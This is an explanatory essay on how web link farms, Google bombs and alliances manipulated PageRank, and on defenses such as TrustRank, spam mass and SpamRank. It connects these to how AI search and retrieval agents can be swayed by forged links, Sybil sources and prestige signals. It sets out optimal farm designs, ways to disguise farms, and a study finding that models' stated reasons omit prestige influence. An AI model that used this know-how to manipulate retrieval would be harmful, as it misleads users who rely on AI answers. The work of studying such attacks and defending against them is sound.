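# What web spam and link farms teach about manipulating AI retrieval trust

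## Why connections came to stand for trust, in search engines and in AI agents

Structure-based trust means judging a source by who links to it, cites it, endorses it or agrees with it, instead of checking what it says. Scholars have long treated much-cited articles as important. Search engines applied the same idea in the late 1990s, when they began ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. AI systems that read the web for their users now rely on it too, partly through search engines. The shortcut is useful because nobody can check everything. But anyone who gains from a high rank has a reason to manufacture connections, and people have done so on the web, in academic publishing and on Wikipedia.

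### Why search engines looked outside the page

Early web search engines took their methods from library systems, which ranked documents by their words. The standard method, the vector space model, gives a term more weight the more often it appears in a document and less weight if it appears in many documents. It then ranks documents by how well they match the query.

Ranking web pages by how well their text matched the query gave poor results even when nobody was cheating. Brin and Page's 1998 paper introducing Google, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, describes a major search engine that answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a three-word insult and a picture. The page matched closely because the query made up most of its text. The paper also reports that in November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned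 its own search page in the top ten results for its own name.

In *Hyperlink Analysis for the Web* (2001), Monika Henzinger, then director of research at Google, argued that any ranking that uses only a page's own content is open to manipulation, because the person who wants the rank also writes the content. For example, under the vector space model, repeating the word "car" a thousand times would help a page rank for "car". Some authors hid such text in an invisible font, and companies sold advice on how to manipulate rankings.

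So the evidence had to come from somebody else. Human-edited directories such as Yahoo! supplied some, but Brin and Page thought them expensive, slow to improve and unable to cover obscure topics. Academic citation suggested a cheaper source, the links between pages. Eugene Garfield had developed citation analysis in the 1950s, and a link resembles a reference in that an author usually adds it to send readers somewhere useful. Henzinger stated the assumption that a link from page A to page B is a recommendation of B by the author of A, on the condition that the two authors are "hopefully" independent of each other. A forged connection appears to meet this condition but breaks it.

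A count of links is easy to inflate, because anyone can create many pages that all point to one. PageRank was meant to fix this by weighting each link according to the score of the page it comes from.

### The random surfer

Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd described the method in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). They imagined a "random surfer" who starts on some page and keeps clicking links at random, never going back, but eventually gets bored and jumps to another page. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

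As an equation, in the notation of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, this is

p = cT′p + (1 − c)/N

Here p is the list of scores, one for each page, and N is the number of pages. T is a table of links whose entry in row i and column j is 1 divided by the number of links leaving page i if i links to j, and zero otherwise. T′ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, so T′p adds up the score each page receives from the pages linking to it. The damping factor c, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. The last term is each page's equal share of the jumps.

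Take a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With c at 0.85 the jump term is 0.15/3, or 0.05, and the equation becomes:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

The solution is 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C, which add up to 1. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links to nothing else. B's link comes from A, which splits its contribution between two links. For a real web, a computer starts with arbitrary scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

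Much of the later history of link spam depends on the jump. Suppose someone adds a fourth page, D, which links to B but has no links pointing to it. If jumps are spread evenly over all pages, D scores 0.15/4, or 0.0375, and passes 85% of that to B. If every jump goes to A instead, D scores zero and passes nothing to B. A uniform jump gives every page a little rank to pass on, including pages a manipulator has just created, and a link farm collects those small amounts. When the surfer jumps only to chosen pages, other pages can receive rank only through links that lead out from the chosen ones, which is the idea behind the seed sets of later defenses. Brin and Page wrote that restricting the jump to one page or a group of pages could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

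### What the inventors expected of manipulators

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* describes rankings in which the jump leads to chosen pages as personalized, since those pages could be one reader's favorites, and calls such rankings "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". It argues that to rise in one, a page needs a link from an important page or links from a great many unimportant ones. The worst manipulation it foresees is buying links on important sites, which it considers under control because it costs money.

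"The PageRank Citation Ranking" concedes a weakness in one variant, a compromise in which the random surfer jumps only to the front pages of web servers. Someone could manipulate the rankings by setting up many servers that all point to one site.

The claim of immunity therefore covered only the chosen jump, not the uniform one, and the concession shows what happens when outsiders can add pages to the chosen group. As long as they can't, the reasoning about free pages holds up well. The reasoning about money is much weaker, because a price deters a buyer only while it exceeds what the buyer expects to earn, and the top result for a commercial query can earn a great deal. By 2001 Henzinger was reporting that the companies that had once stuffed pages with words were creating links to lift their clients' pages. She thought search engines would need more sophisticated techniques and would have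 to keep them secret.

### Where connections reach an AI agent

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, but with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) it answers from documents fetched for the question. AI search services such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews apply this to the web, fetching pages and writing one answer with citations. A deep-research agent runs many searches on a question and writes a report with sources. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent's early findings change its later queries, which documents it chooses and when it stops. A source found early can therefore affect much more than the sentence that cites it.

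Connections can sway an AI agent at five points. The first is the search ranking, because the agent usually works from a list that a search engine has already ordered. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines and through Google and Bing. When an AI engine and a traditional one returned the same domain, its most common position in the traditional results was first (23.27% of the time on Bing and 14.53% on Google).

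It is harder to say how much the agent inherits. Only 38% of all the domains appeared in both kinds of engine. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found even less overlap within Google's own products. On average, AI Overviews and the ordinary results for a query shared 18% of the sources that appeared in either list, and Gemini and the ordinary results shared 16%. The low overlap limits how much the agent inherits but doesn't rule inheritance out, because AI search often splits a question into several queries, and a link-based ranking may have ordered the results for those.

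The agent then picks from what it has fetched, and may favor prominent domains. It may also treat five pages that make the same claim as five confirmations, even when four of them copied the fifth. Graph-based retrieval uses another kind of connection. Software first turns a collection of documents into a network of people, things and relations, then uses that network to choose passages for the model, so a planted relation can change what the model reads. An agent choosing a tool or another agent to work with may also consult reputation scores, which add up ratings and endorsements.

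Several of these are vulnerable to Sybil identities, which are accounts, sites or agents that look separate but belong to one party. A link farm is a Sybil attack that uses web pages. Similarly, one party could write all of the five agreeing reports, or open the accounts that endorse its tool.

### How far AI search prefers prominent sites

Many studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the preference for prominent domains, one of the five, and their results at first seem to contradict each other. Most use a domain's traffic rank or search position, rather than its link count, as a proxy for how well connected it is. These proxies are reasonable because well-linked sites tend to get a lot of traffic, but a site can get heavy traffic with few links, and search position depends on much besides links.

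Zhang and colleagues compared the popularity of cited domains using Tranco, a public ranking in which 1 is the most popular. The median domain cited by ChatGPT ranked 713th, close to Google's 746th, while Gemini's median was 3,805th and Copilot's 3,912th. They concluded that every AI engine except ChatGPT returns less popular domains than traditional search does. Their medians support this conclusion for Google but not consistently for Bing, whose median was 2,412th, because Perplexity and Google's AI Mode both had more popular median domains than Bing.

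They also trained a classifier to tell domains that only AI engines cited from domains that only traditional engines returned. The two most informative features were low popularity and a large number of outgoing links. That's only a correlation, but a defender should notice it because a site's owner can add outgoing links at will, while incoming links have to come from other people, at least in principle.

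Other comparisons also show that AI search draws on less popular sites than ordinary search does. On 11,500 test queries, Grossman and colleagues found that Google's traditional results were significantly more likely to come from popular, government or educational sites than the sources used by AI Overviews or Gemini. But the gap can be small. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), 23.3% of the domains AI Overviews cited were missing from Cisco's list of the million busiest, compared with 21.2% for ordinary results.

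Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including the search results behind each answer. The pages the chatbots cited came from more popular domains than the pages their searches returned.

The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Zhang and Grossman compared AI search with Google or Bing, while Amani compared the sources a chatbot cited with those its own searches had returned. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 addresses for each prompt, and it cited 13.3% of all the addresses returned. On this evidence, AI search often draws on a wider and more obscure pool than Google's first page, then tends to cite the better-known sources within it. A manipulator may therefore find it fairly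 easy to get a page into the pool but harder to get it cited.

Even so, a few domains take a large share of results and citations. Amani and colleagues found that ten domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's search results and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both lists but were absent from Claude's. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the top 25 domains received between 15.56% (Copilot) and 31.58% (Perplexity) of citations, although most of the domains each engine cited received no more than two. The extreme case is Baidu's Wenxin, where twenty domains received 70.8% of citations, according to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026).

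Popular sites may simply have better pages, so none of this shows that a site's name matters in itself. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the name from that of page quality. They had 12 models search for products, hotels and scholarly papers, compared items that met the same requirements, and rotated the lists so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favored some sources and avoided others, and their preferences were largely the same.

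In cases where a model chose exactly one of two items, and the item from a preferred source met one requirement fewer than the item from a disfavored source, the model picked the worse item 68% of the time at the median. When the worse item came from the disfavored source, the model picked it 2% of the time. Putting a preferred source's label on an unchanged item raised its chances in every model and domain, so the name itself accounts for part of the preference. The preferred name need not be the biggest. All 12 models favored Walmart but only two favored Target, and ten favored Booking.com while half avoided Expedia.

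The experiment that comes closest to testing connectedness itself uses academic papers, where citations are the connections. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one paper out of ten. They kept titles and abstracts fixed and swapped citation counts, venues, affiliations and author h-indices (a measure of how often others cite an author's work) between high-prestige and low-prestige papers. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases overall, and in 22% to 27% of cases for the three large commercial models.

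These figures probably overstate the effect of prestige. The models ran at default settings, where repeating an identical prompt can also change the pick, and only 40.9% of the changes went toward the paper with more prestige. The test that gave middling papers inflated credentials is more informative about forgery. Models picked those papers 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance. In a pilot on three small open models, venue prestige had about two and a half times the weight of citation counts, so forged citations alone might help less than a forged venue.

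Telling the models firmly to ignore prestige cut the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of prestige in their written justifications fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so an agent's stated reasons don't reliably show whether connections swayed it.

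## How a link farm raises a page's rank

A link farm is a group of pages under one party's control, linked together to raise the rank of a chosen page. PageRank's uniform jump gives every page a small score, and the farm's links pass these scores to the chosen page. In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated how much a farm can gain this way and which arrangement of links gains the most. They answered the worry that their analysis might help spammers by saying that spammers already used all of these techniques widely.

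### The best arrangement of links

The farm in their model has one target page, which the spammer wants people to find, and k boosting pages, which exist only to raise the target's score. The spammer controls every link on these pages. Domain names, hosting and labor cost money, so k has a limit.

A farm can also pick up links from pages the spammer doesn't own, for example through blog comments. The rank from these links is called leakage, written λ. If an outside page has a score of 10/N and five links, one of which goes to the target, it contributes 2/N to λ. The spammer can look for more such links but has little influence over the scores of the pages that carry them.

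The target scores highest when every boosting page links only to the target, all links from outside the farm go to the target, and the target links back to one or more boosting pages. Any other link from a boosting page diverts part of the boost. Even a link that reaches the target through another boosting page loses some of it, because each step passes on only 85% of the score.

Linking back to the boosting pages also raises the target's score. If the target links only to boosting pages, and they link only to the target, then 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the target's score returns to it after two steps. About 72% of that returns after two more, and so on. Together, these returns multiply the target's score by 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6.

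### What a farm earns

The formula follows from two equations. Each boosting page has a score b, made up of its share of the jumps and its share of what the target passes back. The target, with score p0, receives its own share of the jumps, the leakage, and nearly everything the boosting pages have:

b = (1 − c)/N + c·p0/k

p0 = (1 − c)/N + cλ + c·k·b

Putting the first into the second gives Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's Theorem 1:

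p0 = [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

With c at 0.85, this comes to about 3.06λ + (0.46k + 0.54)/N. A farm with 1,000 boosting pages and no leakage from outside links therefore gives its target a score of 460/N. That is 460 times the average score on a web without dead ends, which is 1/N.

The farm's 1,001 pages together hold a score of 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages. The links between them concentrate 460/N of that on the target and leave each boosting page with about 0.54/N. Each new page brings in its own share of the random jumps, so ten times as many boosting pages give the target about ten times the score.

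Pages were also easy to make. Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin (2004), in *Ranking the Web Frontier*, saw no reasonable upper bound on the number of addresses a search engine could find, since many sites generated pages automatically from databases. They calculated PageRank for a sample of 100 million pages, and 11 of the top 20 addresses were pornographic. According to Baeza-Yates, Castillo and López (2005), in *Pagerank Increase under Different Collusion Topologies*, all 11 reached the top 20 by concentrating in one page the rank that many pages received from PageRank's random jumps.

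A farm also increases how much its target gains from outside links. A page without a farm gains 0.85λ from these links, while the target gains 3.06λ, or 3.6 times as much. One link from a page that has a score of 1,000/N and ten links in all adds as much to the target's score as 667 boosting pages. If the random jump never landed on the farm's pages, as happens when trust starts from a seed set, outside links would be the farm's only source of score.

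Du, Shi and Zhao (2007), in *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank*, found a mistake in the proof that this arrangement is best. The proof treats leakage, the score that outside pages pass to the farm, as fixed. But a spammer who can post one link on a blog can often post several, and so take a larger share of the score the blog passes on. In their six-page example, the target's score rose by half a percent, from 0.4223 to 0.4245, when an outside page linked to a boosting page as well as to the target. They accept that the original arrangement was very close to the best.

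### Alliances of farms

Two spammers can both gain by joining their farms, but only if they choose the right links. If all the boosting pages link to both targets, each target gets the average of the two original scores, so the owner of the larger farm loses. If instead the two targets link to each other and drop their links back to the boosting pages, both gain. The farms' total score stays the same, but less of it goes to the boosting pages, which the spammers don't need to rank.

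| Arrangement, with c = 0.85 and no leakage | Target's score, in multiples of 1/N |
|---|---|
| A page with no links to it | 0.15 |
| 1,000 boosting pages, target has no links | 128 |
| 1,000 boosting pages, target links back | 460 |
| Two farms of 1,000, targets link only to each other | 851 each |

In their talk on the paper, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina said the alliance gives a 6.7-fold increase in PageRank over the simplest farm. One person can also run all the farms in an alliance. By the same formulas, someone with 2,000 boosting pages could raise one target's PageRank to 919/N or two targets' to 851/N each.

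A larger alliance can break up if a member would score higher alone. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered ten farms with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosting pages. The largest farm's target scores 4,595/N on its own but only about 4,320/N if the ten targets link to one another in a ring, so its owner would do better to leave or to charge the others for staying. If every target links to every other, the largest farm's target rises to 5,200/N and the smallest farm's rises from 460/N to about 4,150/N. Every owner then has a reason to stay, although the smallest farm gains the most.

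### When ordinary sites link to one another

Existing websites can collude by linking to one another, without creating any new pages. Baeza-Yates and his colleagues proved that the group's total gain depends on how well connected it already was. If no outside pages link to the group and its members previously linked only to outside pages, its total score can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − c), or 6.7. If the group already attracts half of everyone's links, weighted by the score of the linking page, the factor is only 1.7.

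They tested this on a simulated web of about 106,000 pages by linking every page in a group of up to 100 to every other page in the group. All the pages in the lowest-ranked group rose into the top 10%, while highly ranked groups gained little. For comparison with a score of 460/N, the 50 highest-scoring pages in the simulation shared a tenth of the total score, or about 210 times the average each, though the top pages of a much larger web would score further above the average.

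Their other test used the real links among 310,486 Spanish websites, collected in 2004. They took 242 sites from the directory of an agency that certified website quality, altered the links among them in the data, and recalculated the ranking.

| Links among the 242 sites | Average position (0 is last, 1 is first) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Their real links | 0.77 |
| One added site that lists them all | 0.82 |
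| Ring | 0.93 |
| Star | 0.96 |
| Every site links to every other | 0.99 |

The sites didn't need the full set of links. When each linked to about ten others chosen at random, their average position was already 0.985. These positions are based on PageRank alone, and search engines also used other signals. Even at 0.99, some 3,100 sites would rank higher. But a modest exchange of links would have lifted these respectable sites past most of their competitors. Baeza-Yates and colleagues left open whether search engines should accept such linking among good sites.

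### How farms hid

The most profitable farms were also the easiest to recognize. Software generated many of the large ones, so thousands of pages had exactly the same number of links, which is rare among ordinary pages. The Spanish data contained several groups of dozens of sites whose addresses combined a city's name with that of a tour operator or hotel company.

A search engine can also compare a group's total score with the score the group receives from outside. Targets that link only to one another recirculate the score they receive, so the ratio approaches 1/(1 − c), again 6.7. Bloggers who often link to each other can also produce a high ratio. The test is therefore good at finding tightly linked groups, but somebody still has to decide which are spam.

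Spammers responded by making their farms irregular. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina thought the more sophisticated and higher-ranking spammers typically did this, and their calculations show that the disguise need not weaken the boost much. If two boosting pages link to a third instead of to the target, and the third links to the target, the three together raise the target's rank as much as 2 × 0.85 + 1, or 2.7, pages that link to it directly. The spammer loses only a tenth of the boost.

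Du and colleagues worked out the best farm under several such restrictions, including one where some boosting pages must not link directly to the target. Those pages should then link to pages whose only link goes to the target. This helps a defender because the rank still flows through pages that lead nowhere else, one step further back. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina likewise expected the ratio test to keep working on disguised farms, while looking for identical link counts often failed.

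According to *Fully personalized PageRank and algebraic methods to distribute a random walker* (2025), there were many attempts in the 2000s to exploit PageRank with link farms, before Google adopted modified versions that filter link spam. Link farms haven't disappeared, though. In *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs*, Carragher, Herdrich and colleagues (2025) found what looks like link farming in the pro-Kremlin Pravda network.

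### Google bombs

People can also raise a page's rank without owning a link farm. In a Google bomb, many people link to the same page using the same clickable words, known as anchor text. Search engines treat those words as a description of the page, so the page can rank for a phrase it doesn't contain.

The best-known case used the phrase "miserable failure", which Dick Gephardt, a Democratic presidential candidate, had applied to President George W. Bush in 2003. That October, a programmer named George Johnston began a campaign on his blog to link the phrase to Bush's official biography on the White House website. About six weeks later, the biography was Google's first result for the phrase, according to *Engineering Google Results to Make a Political Point* (McNichol, 2004). Conservatives then tried to replace it with pages about Michael Moore, Jimmy Carter and Hillary Clinton.

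It's unclear how many links this took. Johnston didn't know, but said a handful of blogs had played a major part. ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure* put the number at a few hundred at most. Tatum's *Deconstructing Google bombs* later collected 2,690 links to the biography. After removing duplicate domains, it traced 43% to government sites and 43% to blogs and personal pages. But Search Engine Watch's *Looking At Google Bombs, But Not Very Well* (2005) objected that Google disclosed only some of the links it knew about, and that MSN's search engine listed nearly 30,000.

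Whatever the number, it was small compared with the millions of people who might see the result. Some other bombs may have needed only 20 links, according to McNichol, because the popularity of the linking sites and the obscurity of the phrase mattered more than the number of links. Few pages compete for an obscure phrase. Craig Silverstein, Google's director of technology, doubted that anyone could do the same to a query with well-defined results, such as "IBM".

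Google also played down the harm, saying the prank had not displaced any legitimate site. ClickZ disagreed, pointing out that Gephardt's campaign site, where the phrase came from, had fallen from third to seventh in three weeks.

A link bomb is hard to detect because the attackers don't need to link to one another, so the most effective bomb looks like unrelated pages that happen to link to the same target. Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2011), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, proved that attackers who control only their own links raise the target's score most when each links to the target and nothing else. In a web that contains only the target and 1,000 attackers, the target's score rises 851-fold by their formulas if the attackers do this, but less than sevenfold if they also all link to one another. Linking every member to every other helps a group whose members all want to rise,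 as in the Spanish experiment, but it wastes most of the boost when only one page matters.

Google was slow to act against Google bombs. Mayer (2005), writing for the company in *Googlebombing 'failure'*, said it didn't condone the practice but was reluctant to alter results by hand. Bar-Ilan (2007), in *Google bombing from a time perspective*, examined nine once-successful bombs that were 10 to 40 months old in August 2005 and found that six of the target pages still held top positions.

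In January 2007, Google (2007) announced an algorithm that analyzed links to reduce the effect of many Googlebombs. Affected searches then usually returned articles about the prank instead. Google knew of fewer than a hundred well-known Googlebombs and had given them low priority, but it acted because more and more people took the results for its own opinion. After a White House page again turned up in the results for "failure", Cutts explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that Google suppressed known bombs continuously but looked for new ones only occasionally. It caught this one when it next looked for new ones.

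## TrustRank: letting trust start only from checked pages

TrustRank removes the score that a link farm gets from PageRank's uniform jump. People check a small seed set of pages, and the random surfer jumps only to the ones they approve.

Page and his coauthors had suggested such a restricted jump in 1998. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) worked out how to choose the pages to jump to and tested the result on a search engine's index. Search companies employed staff to find spam by hand, which was slow and expensive. TrustRank could pick out pages for them to inspect, or a search engine could use the scores directly to rank spam lower.

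### How trust spreads

TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. A spam page offers readers little, so someone writing a good page has no reason to link to it. Spammers often link to good pages, but these links don't make the spam pages more trusted, because trust passes only from the linking page to the page it links to.

Gyöngyi and colleagues described two ways spammers get links from good pages. Spammers posted links on unmoderated message boards. They also built honey pots, which are pages with useful content, such as copies of Unix documentation, and hidden links to spam. When people link to a honey pot for its content, they also boost the spam it links to.

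Because of such tricks, a page is less certain to be good the further it lies from a seed, so TrustRank reduces trust at every step. It also splits a page's trust among all its links, since an author who adds a handful of links has probably chosen them more carefully than one who adds hundreds. PageRank's equation already does both, and only the jump has to change:

t = cT′t + (1 − c)d

Here t is the list of trust scores, and d splits the jumps equally among the approved seeds and gives none to other pages. T′ and c are the same as before, with c = 0.85.

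Gyöngyi and colleagues give an example with four good pages and three spam pages. A human checker approves two good pages and rejects one spam page, but one of the approved pages links to the rejected one. The approved pages score 0.18 and 0.15. The rejected page scores 0.13, slightly more than a good page the checker never looked at (0.12). The fourth good page scores zero because nothing links to it. The equation doesn't include rejections, so a search engine has to remove known spam separately.

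### Choosing the seeds

A good seed leads to many other pages, so Gyöngyi and colleagues used inverse PageRank to find candidates. This is PageRank calculated with every link reversed, so a page scores highly if it links to many pages that also link to many pages. They also considered choosing pages with high ordinary PageRank, which would reach fewer pages but more of those likely to appear at the top of search results. Inverse PageRank did slightly better on simulated webs.

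Gyöngyi and colleagues then applied it to everything the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, several billion pages, which they grouped into 31 million sites. The top of the list was full of spam because anyone can add outgoing links, and some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large human-edited list of websites. The researchers therefore took the first 25,000 sites and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the top 1,250 by hand and approved 178, or one in every 174,000 sites in the index.

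So few sites passed because each had to be free of spam and have a clearly identifiable organization, such as a government body, school or company, controlling its content. Gyöngyi and colleagues reasoned that such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

These rules favor established institutions. An independent expert's excellent site could fail all of them if it had few outgoing links, no directory entry and no organization behind it. Gyöngyi and colleagues sampled the sites they had dropped for lack of a directory entry and found very few reputable ones. But those sites were all among the first 25,000, so the check couldn't detect good sites with few outgoing links.

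A checker who can't read a site can't approve it as a seed, so all the sites in some languages may depend on links from seeds in other languages. Gyöngyi did the checking himself, and when he later judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites to test the method, he couldn't evaluate 43 of them, mostly East Asian sites without an English translation.

A seed set can also favor some subjects over others, since pages on the subjects it covers well receive more trust. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up, addressed this by dividing the seeds by topic and calculating trust separately for each topic. That reduces the advantage of well-covered subjects, but somebody still has to choose the topics and find good seeds for them.

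### What the AltaVista test found

To test TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. The first group contained 86 sites and the last contained 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each group, so the sample heavily overrepresented the sites searchers were most likely to see. Of the 1,000 sampled sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam.

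They then made TrustRank groups of the same sizes. Spam made up almost 20% of the sites in the second PageRank group and half of those in the ninth and tenth, but virtually none of those in the top five TrustRank groups. Under TrustRank, spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while most reputable sites stayed about where they were.

TrustRank worked much less well further down the ranking. If a search engine had kept only the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% of the sample sites it kept would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. It would also have dropped 45% of the good sites. TrustRank was therefore useful for cleaning the top of the results, but a poor test of whether an ordinary site deserved a place in the index. It also gave a score of zero to the 13 million sites that had no incoming links, so it couldn't separate the good ones from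 the bad. PageRank couldn't either, and these sites ranked too low for many searchers to see.

Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the test, which is that one of the method's inventors judged both the seeds and the sample. He had learned to recognize spam by watching a search company's experts, who had no time for the weeks of checking. The difference at the top of the ranking seems too large for his bias to explain, but the smaller differences lower down are less certain.

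### What seeding does to a farm

A short calculation shows why the top groups were so clean. Take the best farm from the previous section, with a target whose score is p0 and k boosting pages that each score b. If none of them is a seed, none receives a share of the jumps. Each boosting page has only what the target passes back to it, and the target has only the leakage λ and what the boosting pages return:

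b = c·p0/k

p0 = cλ + c·k·b

Putting the first into the second gives p0 = cλ + c²·p0, and therefore:

p0 = cλ/(1 − c²)

Boosting pages beyond the first no longer raise the target's score. With c at 0.85, the target scores 3.06λ whether the farm has one boosting page or a million, and 0.85λ if it has none. A farm without leakage scores zero. To make the two systems comparable, the table assumes that outside pages pass on the same amount under both.

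| Boosting pages | Leakage | Target's score with a uniform jump | Target's score with seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 460/N | 0 |
| 10,000 | none | 4,595/N | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100/N | 766/N | 306/N |
| 10,000 | 100/N | 4,901/N | 306/N |

A spammer then has to earn links from sites that trust already reaches, buy them or get them by deception. Extra pages can help only by attracting real links, as honey pots do.

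Seeding also makes some links far more valuable. With 178 seeds, each receives at least 0.15/178 of all the trust. If a seed has 1,000 links and one of them leads to a farm's target, that link would give the target at least 80 times the average site's score on a web the size of AltaVista's. With a uniform jump, a spammer would need about 173 boosting sites to get as much. If the seed had only 100 links, the target would get 800 times the average.

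Spammers can also share these links. Suppose one spammer's target has trusted links, another's has none, and the two targets link only to each other. The first target still scores 3.06λ, because the second replaces the first's boosting pages. The second scores 2.60λ. Someone who has obtained a trusted link can therefore pass most of its value to a partner without lowering their own target's score, so they have good reason to sell this help.

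Amit Singhal, a principal scientist at Google, estimated that spammers could have made $4.5 billion from search spam in 2004 if they had fooled every search engine on every commercial query. A small part of that would have paid for many trusted links.

### Spam mass

A low TrustRank score doesn't identify a link farm, because an honest but obscure page also scores low. In 2006 the three inventors of TrustRank and Pavel Berkhin proposed a measure called spam mass, which estimates how much of a page's PageRank comes from outside a trusted core. It uses two scores for each page. One is ordinary PageRank, p. The other, q, is the part of p that originates in jumps to the core. The page's relative spam mass is

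m = (p − q)/p

In the table, the target of the farm with 1,000 boosting pages and leakage of 100/N has a PageRank of 766/N. If all the leakage originates in the core, the core supplies 306/N of that, so the target's relative mass is 0.6. Without leakage it would be 1. Pages with both a high PageRank and a relative mass near 1 have probably benefited from farms. PageRank matters here because an obscure page can easily have a high relative mass but can't have gained much from spam.

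The core has to be much larger than TrustRank's seed set, because the calculation treats support from any good page outside the core as suspicious. On Yahoo!'s map of about 73 million web hosts, the core contained roughly half a million, mostly belonging to schools, universities and governments. This was still a small part of the good web, so the method scaled up the core's contribution. It found tens of thousands of hosts that benefited heavily from link spam.

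It also flagged some good hosts, mainly from the Chinese trading company Alibaba, a Brazilian blogging service and the Polish web. Each was a large community whose members linked to one another, and the core barely covered any of them, so they looked like farms. Adding a few of Alibaba's main hosts to the core largely corrected the error there.

Gaps in coverage do more harm here than in TrustRank, where a community that the seeds miss may rank lower than it should. A community that the core misses may be suspected of spamming. The Alibaba case was easy to correct, but only because somebody looked at the flagged hosts and recognized them.

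### SpamRank

SpamRank, which Hungarian researchers proposed in 2005, needs no trusted list. It examines each page's supporters, the pages that contribute to its PageRank. An honest page should have many supporters with low scores, fewer with middling scores and very few with high ones, in roughly the same proportions as the web as a whole. In a simple link farm, the boosting pages all have nearly the same score.

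The method first finds each page's supporters by simulating about a thousand random walks from every page. It then sorts the supporters into score ranges and checks whether their numbers fall at a steady rate from one range to the next. If they don't, the supporters receive a penalty. Finally, it runs PageRank again with the surfer jumping to penalized pages in proportion to their penalties. This spreads suspicion along links to the pages the supporters were boosting, much as TrustRank spreads trust from its seeds.

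The researchers tested SpamRank on 31.2 million pages from German sites, collected in April 2004. The pages it ranked as most suspicious included a lot of spam, but in a fresh sample of 100 pages from the top five of its 20 groups, more than half were not spam. Most of these were forums, online shops and document archives, where software generates thousands of similar pages that all link to one another. These links affect PageRank just as a link farm's do. The researchers argued that SpamRank was right to mark these pages, since their scores were artificially high whatever the owner intended. That's reasonable if the aim is to correct scores, but a search engine that removed every marked page would lose a lot of useful ones.

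People found the distinction difficult too. The researchers' own judgments on 100 pages had an agreement score of only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Many disagreements were about pages that earned commission by sending visitors to shops. Error rates for any of these methods therefore depend partly on who labeled the pages.

A spammer who knows the test can also pass it by giving the farm's pages the mixture of scores that SpamRank treats as normal. The researchers acknowledged this and recommended combining many signals. *Web Spam Detection* later did this, testing TrustRank alongside PageRank, the share of links that sites return, and other measures. Its classifier used only links but was as precise as the best classifiers that analyzed page text.

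### PageRank at Google today

The US government's antitrust case over Google's search business revealed some details of its ranking methods, most of which Google keeps secret. One exhibit, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), posted by the U.S. Department of Justice, describes PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source". It adds that PageRank feeds into Google's quality score, which Kim considered hugely important even now. That description is much closer to TrustRank than to PageRank's original uniform jump, which treats no source as good in advance. However, the exhibit consists of notes from a call that included Google's lawyers and expert witness, not sworn testimony.

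The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted the phrase in its September ruling on remedies and called PageRank "a key quality signal". But the court also described PageRank in the traditional way, as a measure of how many links a page has and how important they are. The ruling doesn't settle how much Google relies on seeds.

A Google patent first filed in 2006 describes one way to measure such a distance. The method assigns every link a length based on the link and the pages it connects, then finds the shortest path from each seed to the page being scored. The score depends on the page's distance from, for example, the third-closest seed rather than the closest, so a spammer who bought a link from one seed would gain little without also getting close to others.

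The patent's method can also handle many more seeds than running a separate PageRank calculation for each one, so it can cover more languages and subjects. Its examples of seeds are the *New York Times* and Google's own web directory, both well-established sources. Jonathan Tang, a former Google engineer, has said that Google replaced the original PageRank in 2006 with a faster algorithm that gave roughly similar results. The date and the word "distance" fit the patent, but the patent doesn't appear in the notes of Kim's call, so the connection is a guess.

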